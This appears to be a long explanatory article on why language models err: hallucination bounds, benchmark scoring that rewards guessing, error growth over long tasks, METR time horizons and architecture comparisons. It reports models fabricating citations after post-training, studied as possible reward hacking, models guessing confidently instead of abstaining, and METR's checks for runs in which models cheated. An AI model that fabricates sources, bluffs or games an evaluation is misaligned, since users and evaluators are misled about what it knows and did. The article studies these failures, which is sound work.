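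For a person whose birthday never appears in the training data, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid and misclassifies all the true statements, which are half of the test. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%. A model that always abstained would make no errors, but its δ would be large because it would abstain far more often than the people who wrote its training text.

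This proof applies to any model that fits the distribution of its training text, regardless of token order. Kalai and colleagues note that people also produce words one at a time.

To estimate how many facts a base model lacks, they use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in a sample are of people mentioned only once, then about a fifth of the next mentions will be of people not in the sample at all. A base model that imitates its training text will state birthdays it has never seen at about the same rate. For facts that follow no pattern, the theorem is that, with at least 99% probability,

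error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, N is now the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of about 8% for a million birthday mentions and 18% for 100 million.

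Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work in *Nature*, cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns as largely corroborating the relationship. They also point out that references are an exception. Models are notorious for inventing them, even though most books and articles are mentioned in many places, so few references should be singletons. They suggest that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles.

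Some errors don't involve rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

The singleton rate is therefore a lower bound on one kind of error in base models, but most people use models that have been through post-training. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

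### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining.

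If each error loses L points, a guess with probability p of being correct earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, so it beats abstaining only when p is above L/(1 + L).

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Guess only if above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

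Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

The choice of score can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but with a penalty of one point per error, GPT-5-mini would score higher, averaging −0.05 against −0.56 for o4-mini.

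Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in each question, so that a model can decide whether to guess or abstain. They tested this on four frontier models with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42 under ordinary accuracy scoring, but raised it from 0.18 to 0.30 under a stated penalty of one point. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject a safeguard that reduces errors.

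The models still guessed too much when told the penalty. They abstained more as it rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found even less response to the penalty when they tested 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong.

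Changing the reward during training worked better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics, with one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and a penalty for an error. Without a penalty, the model got 11.4% of the problems wrong. A penalty of 1 cut that to 6.25%, and the model still got 87.6% right, about one percentage point fewer than without the penalty. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain on every puzzle.

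Two other training studies support the same conclusion. In *TruthRL* (2025), abstention fell almost to zero when the reward treated abstaining the same as answering wrongly, but persisted when abstaining had its own neutral reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

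These experiments are good evidence that training rewards affect how often a model guesses. They don't test whether developers choose rewards that encourage guessing because of benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another reason that training can reward guessing. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models trained on their ratings learn to score those answers higher. If that is a large part of the cause, better benchmark scoring alone won't fix the problem.

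In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for the effect of incentives in released models by putting 900 questions to twelve versions of open-weight models from different stages of training. Citation fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models.

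Before collecting any data, Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, but it did not. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply sources they didn't have. Naboulsi concludes that rewards are a possible but unproven cause, because the study never varied the reward during training.

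Better scores under a stated penalty might not carry over to ordinary use either. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers.

### Proofs that some error is inevitable

Some proofs reach a broader conclusion, that every possible language model must hallucinate. The simplest is in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A model that gives every text a positive probability, as language models commonly do, has some chance of producing a false one, though that chance could be one in a trillion.

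*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses a diagonal argument to show that right answers can be defined so that every computable language model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. In outline, the argument lists every computable model and every possible input, then defines the right answer to input k as some text that none of the first k models produces for that input. The fifth model on the list is therefore wrong on input 5 and on every later input. But no program could compute these right answers, since it would itself be on the list, and nothing suggests that the right answers to real questions resemble them.

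A model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still fail rarely. Suppose users send input 1 half the time, input 2 a quarter of the time, input 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that fails on every input from 21 onward fails on only about one request in a million. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough good training data can make the chance of a hallucination as small as one likes, even when the diagonal argument applies. Their proof uses a program that memorises its training examples, assumes that every example has an acceptable answer, and may require an enormous number of examples. Like the inevitability proofs, it therefore doesn't indicate a real model's error rate.

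## Experiments on how failure grows with length

According to LeCun's formula, the chance of a flawless answer falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. In experiments where a model repeats one operation many times, accuracy stays high for a while and then collapses faster than exponentially. On a varied collection of software tasks, success declines more slowly than exponentially, and models complete some very long tasks.

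### Repeating one operation

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested five models on tasks that repeat a simple operation N times. In the easiest task, the model replaces every letter in a string with the next letter of a short alphabet. Each replacement is independent of the others. In the second task, the model adds two N-digit numbers and must carry digits from one column to the next. In the third, which comes from quantum mechanics, the model multiplies two Pauli strings, which are rows of the symbols I, X, Y and Z. Fixed rules give the product at each position, and the model must also keep track of an overall factor of 1, i, −1 or −i.

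The models had no calculator, code or other tools, and an answer counted as correct only if every position was correct. Hou and colleagues usually posed 100 problems at each length, with ten in each prompt. The table shows the length at which half of the answers were correct.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, alphabet of 4 | 7 | 12 | – | – | – |
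| Letters, alphabet of 13 | 10 | 21 | 16 | 55 | 167 |
| Addition | 79 | 344 | 244 | 73 | – |
| Pauli strings | 32 | 89 | – | – | – |

These lengths don't carry over from one task to another. Grok 4 handled strings of letters more than three times as long as Claude Sonnet 4 did, but Claude Sonnet 4 added numbers more than three times as long as Grok 4 did. The lengths may also depend on the format of the test. Each prompt contained ten problems, so a reply at a length of 20 contained 200 letters. A model that received one problem at a time might handle longer problems.

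A constant, independent error rate would make accuracy fall as e^(−βN). Hou and colleagues rejected this law on all 19 combinations of model and task. They compared curves by a version of AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The exponential curve lost by at least 35 points, and a difference of ten is usually decisive. They fitted this law instead:

accuracy = exp(−β_0 × N × α^(N−1))

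Here β_0 is the error rate on a problem with a single step, and α is the factor by which the error rate per step grows each time the problem gets one step longer. If α is 1, the error rate is constant. The fitted values of α ran from 1.003 to 1.10. Even a value near 1 has a large effect, because the formula raises it to the power N − 1. With the illustrative values β_0 = 0.001 and α = 1.03, half of the answers are right at 76 steps. An exponential curve with the same halfway point looks quite different:

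| Steps | Fitted law | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| 50 | 81% | 63% |
| 76 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 16% | 40% |
| 150 | 0.0005% | 25% |

Someone who tested this imaginary model only on ten steps would measure 98.7% accuracy. If they assumed a constant error rate per step, they would predict 88% accuracy at 100 steps, but the actual figure is 16%.

The evidence that accuracy falls faster than exponentially is much stronger than the evidence for this particular formula. Hou and colleagues also tried three other curves with two parameters each, and one of them, the stretched exponential, fitted best on 14 of the 19 combinations:

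accuracy = exp(−(N/N_0)^γ)

This curve is an ordinary exponential when γ is 1 and has a cliff when γ is larger. The halfway points from all four curves differed by 6% in the median case and 15% at most, so the location of the cliff is more reliable than its exact shape.

Nobody knows what causes the cliff. It comes after tens or hundreds of steps, and the models can read 100,000 tokens or more, so they had not run out of context. Hou and colleagues propose a model from statistical physics in which every position in the answer can disturb every other. It produces a cliff only because they assume that each new position interacts just as strongly with all the earlier ones. The cliff disappears under the scaling that physicists normally use, and they conclude that "the mechanism behind it remains open". Their fits also use only the share of wholly correct answers, which doesn't show whether errors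 pile up toward the end of a long string or become more common throughout it.

The fitted law can be tested by splitting long problems into shorter ones. If the error rate per step grows with the length of a problem, splitting should raise the chance of success, even if nothing checks the pieces. If the error rate is constant, splitting should make no difference. In the example above, a single 100-step problem has a 16% chance of success, but splitting it into two 50-step problems gives a 65% chance that both succeed.

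Hou and colleagues tested this on Pauli strings by asking models to divide each problem, solve the parts separately and combine the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the halfway point rose from about 80 positions to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. The curve fitted to undivided problems predicted, to within 3–6%, how often Pro would get all the parts right, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell 25–31% short of the prediction. When its parts were correct, Flash combined them properly only 82% of the time with two parts and 76% with three. Splitting is therefore useful only for a model that can divide and reassemble the work reliably.

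### A running sum

A model might fail at a long task because it planned badly, lacked some knowledge or made mistakes while carrying out a good plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the last kind of failure by supplying the whole plan and all the necessary knowledge in the prompt. They gave each model a dictionary in which 100 common five-letter words stood for whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both words is 57.

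Sinha and colleagues first turned LeCun's formula around to ask how long a task a model can complete. If p is the constant chance of getting a step right and s is the required success rate, the number of steps is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% barely changes the score on a short test, but it doubles H. H also depends heavily on the required success rate. With a step accuracy of 99.9%, H is 693 steps for a 50% chance of success but only 10 steps for a 99% chance.

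They then tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without intermediate working. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. The models performed almost perfectly when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers, but their accuracy dropped when they also had to keep a running total.

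Larger models lasted for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge. But the accuracy of individual turns fell as the conversation went on, whereas p is constant in the formula. Errors carried over in the total didn't cause this drop, because Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

As such a conversation gets longer, the model has more text to read, and that text contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Any drop in accuracy with an error-free history would be due to the length of the text, and any further drop when they added errors would be due to the errors.

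Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even after a flawless history, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. They propose that a language model learns in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more of them. A learner's own errors create a similar problem in imitation learning.

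Greater model size mostly solved the problem of length but not self-conditioning. Very large models that answered without intermediate working, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors.

Reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors. In thinking mode, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. First, reinforcement learning may train models to get the task right rather than to continue the text plausibly. Second, the software deleted the models' working from previous turns, so they worked through each turn afresh, and their new working didn't refer back to their old answers. The experiment doesn't show which matters more. However, models without thinking also improved when the researchers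 removed older turns from their context, which suggests that deleting the earlier working explains at least part of the benefit.

Milder remedies worked less well. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not prevent self-conditioning when the researchers supplied a history whose reasoning steps contained errors. Telling models to recheck their totals helped some of them in early turns, but it used up context faster, and the models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

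In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and searched for the largest number that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without intermediate working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six. The leading reasoning models of 2025 did far better:

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
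| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

By the formula above, 2,176 steps at 80% would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step. These results are for models that their developers have since replaced, and they depend heavily on the task. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked last here but had the longest additions in Hou and colleagues' experiment.

A running sum is much simpler than most work, and in this test a wrong total counted as failure even if the model later corrected it. To look for self-conditioning in more realistic settings, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, for example, an agent kept rewording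 its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are suggestive at best, because an agent that repeats a bad plan may have been influenced by its own earlier text or may simply not know a better plan, and no one tested which by changing the earlier text.

### Task length in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, because most jobs don't consist of a countable number of identical steps. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. They estimated it at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

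METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then puts the model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each task, with reviewers checking for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, it fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t:

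P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

where T is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success declines. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the curve passes through 80%. Neither number refers to how long the model works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task either, because METR wants tasks that nobody could simply divide up.

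The 80% horizon can be much shorter than the 50% horizon. In February 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements. In May it added a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used.

METR expanded its tests in November 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as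 GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about a human work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

If the original trend of doubling every seven months had continued from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, the time horizon would have reached about 12 hours by November 2026. A 40-hour work week is more than three times as long. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is inexact, but time horizons seem to have grown faster than the original trend.

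The horizons are less certain than their growth. For the January 2026 version of its tests, METR (2026) had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with various assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

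Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using a flexible curve in place of METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 can therefore take much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's assumption did.

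### From 50% to 99%

A 50% chance of success is too low for many uses, and an operator might need 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because an accurate estimate would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort it. Even for a single repeatable task, a tester would need about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%.

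The alternative is to extrapolate from the 50% horizon, but the result depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest one, in which an agent has the same hazard rate throughout a task, so its chance of success has a half-life. The formula is the same as LeCun's, except that it measures task length by the time a human needs instead of by tokens. Under this formula, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would complete 25% of 20-hour tasks and 12.5% of 30-hour tasks.

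Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis that Gus Hamilton had carried out the month before. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use to study how long machines and patients survive:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

where T is again the 50% horizon. The shape parameter k determines how the hazard rate changes. It is constant if k is 1, rises if k is larger and falls if k is smaller. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for the people who attempted the same tasks. Newer models had lower hazard rates overall, but k had barely changed over the years.

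A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it includes, so a better fit alone would not have been convincing. What persuaded Ord was that k was significantly below 1 for every single model. The difference matters most far from the 50% mark. For a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the horizons at other success rates would be:

| Required success rate | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical AI model (k = 0.6) | Human (k = 0.37) |
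|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 10% | 33 hours | 74 hours | 256 hours |

If an agent completes half of 10-hour tasks and its hazard is constant, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time is 10 hours multiplied by ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or 0.0145, which is about 9 minutes. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6 first raises 0.0145 to the power 1/0.6, which gives 0.00086 and a task length of about 31 seconds. For 40-hour tasks, however, the Weibull curve gives a higher success rate than constant hazard does, 20% rather than 6%.

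The human column is a reason to distrust the top row. It implies that a professional who completes half of all ten-hour tasks is 99% reliable only on tasks that take less than half a second, which is too short to do anything useful. The curve may fit the middle of the data well but be badly wrong at the extremes.

According to Ord, METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. But the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. At that ratio, the 31 seconds in the table would become about 10 minutes. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that the 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow the same growth trend as those at 50% and 80%. That may be right, but the growth rate alone doesn't determine how long those horizons are now.

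Researchers also disagree about whether AI models still differ from people in how their success declines as tasks get longer. The test case was Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. Ord had expected it to have a more human-like k because its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was ordinary. He was puzzled to find that its k was similar to other models'. The LessWrong discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* includes the argument that the slope of METR's curve had basically caught up with the human one by then. Both sides note that estimates for individual models are noisy, so one model can't settle the question.

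### Why the curves bend in opposite directions

The Weibull curve and the stretched exponential are the same formula. Fitting Hou and colleagues' data requires an exponent above 1, which means the hazard rate rises, while METR's data give an exponent of about 0.6, which means it falls. The difference in tasks probably explains this, but no experiment has tested why the exponents differ.

Hou and colleagues changed only the number of repetitions. A string of 100 letters involves the same operation as a string of 10, so any drop in accuracy per step must come from length itself. The eight-hour tasks in METR's collection differ from the ten-minute ones in more than length. They may require other skills, and some are much easier for a model than others.

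Mixing tasks of unequal difficulty makes the hazard rate appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, and an agent's success on them has a half-life of 2 hours, while the other half are easy, with a half-life of 50 hours. The agent fails 15% of tasks in the first hour. Of the tasks it hasn't failed after 10 hours, it fails only 2.3% in the eleventh, and of those it hasn't failed after 40 hours, it fails 1.4% in the forty-first. The rate falls because the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks by the tenth hour, so almost all the remaining tasks are easy.

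METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that a model's chance of success varies widely between real tasks, even those of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the length of task at which it was estimated to succeed half the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each of these tasks, it would succeed in all six runs on only 1.6% of them and fail in all six on another 1.6%.

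The title of Ord's article overstates what the data show. METR records whether an agent completed a whole task, not when it went wrong, so a falling hazard rate across tasks doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. The hazard rate within each task could be constant or even rising. The human k of 0.37 is just as ambiguous. People may recover from their mistakes better than models do, but METR's human testers also differ in skill and knowledge, and a more varied group would produce a lower k even if nobody recovered from mistakes.

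Feedback may also contribute, since an agent on a software task can run its code, see an error message and fix the problem. In a simple mathematical model that allows recovery from errors, the chance of being on track levels off instead of falling to zero. Hou and colleagues' models had no tools and received no signal when a letter was wrong.

Self-conditioning could explain some rising hazard rates, but probably not all of them. Sinha and colleagues showed that thinking protected Qwen3 models from mistakes in earlier turns, yet accuracy fell faster than exponentially even for GPT-5 and Grok 4, which are reasoning models. However, the software in Sinha and colleagues' experiment deleted the working from earlier turns, so they didn't test a model writing one long answer with all its working, including any mistakes, still in its context.

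An operator therefore needs to know what the work is like before choosing a failure curve. If the job is to copy 300 invoice lines, the relevant evidence is a test of that job at several lengths, since a trial with 20 lines could miss a sharp rise in failures at 100. If the requests vary widely, an average curve will understate the risk on hard ones and overstate it on easy ones. To find out how the hazard rate changes within a task, researchers would have to run tasks of one kind at different lengths and record the step at which each run went irretrievably wrong.

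## Comparisons between architectures

To show that a model's architecture causes a failure, researchers have to change the architecture and keep everything else the same, including the training data and model size. A few experiments have come close to this for single skills, such as copying a string, but no well-matched comparison exists for reliability in general.

Architectures are hard to compare partly because people use "architecture" for both the kind of neural network and the order in which it generates text. State-space models use a different network from transformers but still generate text from left to right, while most diffusion language models use a transformer but don't generate text in that order. Developers also choose a training objective, such as predicting the next token, and this choice causes some of the failures that critics blame on the architecture.

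### How each design produces text

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To predict the next token, it compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the values. This operation, called attention, happens many times in each layer. It allows the model to retrieve an exact name or number from thousands of tokens earlier. But the model has to keep the keys and values of the whole text in memory, so each new token takes a little more computation than the one before.

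A state-space model, such as Mamba, keeps a summary of fixed size called the state. After reading token x_i, it computes a new state from the old state and that token,

s_i = u(s_{i−1}, x_i)

and predicts the next token from s_i alone. Each token takes the same amount of memory and computation, however long the text is, but the model can't recover any detail that it left out of the state. A hybrid model combines state-space layers with some attention layers, so it can look back at the text more cheaply than a pure transformer can.

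A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks. It predicts a token for every blank at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident in, and uses them to predict the remaining blanks again. It repeats this until no blanks are left. Developers train it by hiding a random share of the tokens in a text and having the model fill them in from the context on both sides. Wang, He and colleagues note in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) that nearly all large diffusion models now work in blocks, typically of 4 to 32 tokens. They fill in the tokens within a block in any order but write the blocks from left to right.

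Filling in several tokens at once is fast, but it can produce combinations that no author would write. Suppose a sentence ends with two blanks for a city, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. The model gives "New" and "Los" 50% each in the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each in the second. If it draws both tokens at once, it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Filling the blanks one at a time avoids this but is slower.

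The compounding-error argument can also apply to models that generate tokens in a different order. If a diffusion model fills in one blank at a time and never changes a token afterward, LeCun's other premises still give it a (1 − e)^n chance of a correct answer. An autoregressive model can correct itself only by writing more text, but some newer diffusion models can go back and replace a token. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) includes this kind of error correction among the building blocks of recent models.

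### Copying and looking things up

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, derived a weakness of state-space models from their design and then found it in experiments. There are D^L possible strings of L symbols from an alphabet of D. If the state can take only |S| different values, and |S| is smaller than D^L, some strings must lead to the same state, and the model will give the same output for all of them. On random strings, its chance of failing to make a perfect copy is therefore at least

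1 − |S| / D^L

For example, a model with a 10-bit state can copy at most 0.1% of strings of 20 binary digits. Real states are far larger. A state of one thousand 32-bit numbers can hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so the theorem doesn't rule out copying a page of text.

A two-layer transformer can copy much longer strings by searching the original for the last few symbols it wrote, then writing the symbol that follows them. This method goes wrong when those symbols occur twice in the original, and the small transformers that Jelassi and colleagues trained made more mistakes on strings that repeated a run of five or more symbols.

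They also compared two families of pretrained models, Pythia transformers and Mamba state-space models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both were trained on the same text, and Mamba was slightly better at predicting it. The researchers gave each model a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. Once the book had 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer beat the largest Mamba model, which had almost seven times as many parameters. When the models had to copy 300-token passages whose words had been shuffled, even the largest Mamba got none right. Choosing between these models by how well they predicted text would have meant picking the worse one for these tasks.

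State-space models are much better at finding information in a text when the query comes before the text. In one experiment, small models had to find a short sequence in a longer text and report what followed it. The state-space models did poorly on texts longer than those in training when the sequence was given after the text, but succeeded at every length tested when it was given first. With the sequence already held in the state, they could ignore everything else. Operators of such models might therefore get better results by putting the question before the document.

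These results date from early 2024 and apply to pure state-space models. Jelassi and colleagues recommended hybrids, and developers have since released several, including IBM's Granite 4.0. The theorem doesn't apply to hybrids, because their attention layers have a memory that grows with the text.

### Finding a path

Other failures come from the training objective. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a puzzle in which several paths lead away from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of all the connections, the starting point at the centre, and a goal at the end of one path, and must write the path from start to goal. The easy solution is to work backward from the goal, since only one connection leads into each point.

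In next-token training, the model is given the correct beginning of each answer and predicts the next token. After the first step of the path, this requires no planning, because the model can look up the current point in the list of connections and write the point that follows it. Once the model has learned this shortcut, only the first step provides a training signal for the backward search, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a single token is too little to learn it from.

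The trained models picked a first step at random and then followed that path to its end. With d paths, their accuracy was about 1/d, or 20% when there were five, even after training on 200,000 examples and answering all of them correctly. The result was the same for a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, so the architecture wasn't the cause. As in the factoring example, nearly all the risk comes at one step. With five paths, the hazard rate is 80% at the first step and close to zero after that, so doubling the number of steps should barely increase the risk.

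Bachmann and Nagarajan then trained models to write the path backward, from goal to start. Accuracy rose sharply, and even models trained from scratch could solve the puzzle, although they still wrote one token at a time. In another experiment, the researchers hid the correct beginning of the answer during training, so the models had to predict the whole path from the graph. This worked on some easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't learn even the training examples.

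*Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens*, a 2025 follow-up that tests training models to predict several future tokens at once, reports that modern next-token models still do poorly on this puzzle. It should be easier for reasoning models, because they can write out the path backward before answering, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan's models had to answer immediately.

### Planning a rhyme

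Next-token training can produce models that plan ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers found that activity at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings.

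The researchers changed this activity to test whether it affected the output. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green", the line ended in "green". The ending the model had already selected therefore partly determined the words before it, although the model still wrote them one at a time.

This is good evidence that a token-by-token model can look beyond the next token, but weak evidence about planning over longer distances, since a line of verse is only a few words long. The method also relies on a simplified copy of the model, and the researchers said it gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The finding doesn't show how often the model's plans are good.

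### Facts in reverse

A model that has learned a fact in one direction often can't state it in the other. Suppose its training text says that the composer of the *Harbour Suite* is Mira Holt. The model may name the composer correctly but fail to say what Holt composed. Berglund and colleagues, who first reported this failure, called it the reversal curse.

The 2026 paper *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out that when a title comes before a name in the training text, next-token training gives the model practice at predicting the name from the title but not the title from the name. A diffusion model should have less trouble predicting the title, because its training sometimes hides the title and leaves the name visible. *Large Language Diffusion Models*, the 2025 paper that introduced the diffusion model LLaDA, tested this on 496 pairs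 of lines from famous Chinese poems. Each model received one line and had to give the next or previous line.

| Model | Next line | Previous line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% | 48.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% | 37.9 points |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% | 6.4 points |

LLaDA's accuracy is similar in both directions, mostly because it is worse at the easier task of giving the next line. Compared with Qwen2.5, it was 4 points better at giving the previous line and 27 points worse at giving the next. The three models had different training data, so the table can't show how much of either difference comes from diffusion.

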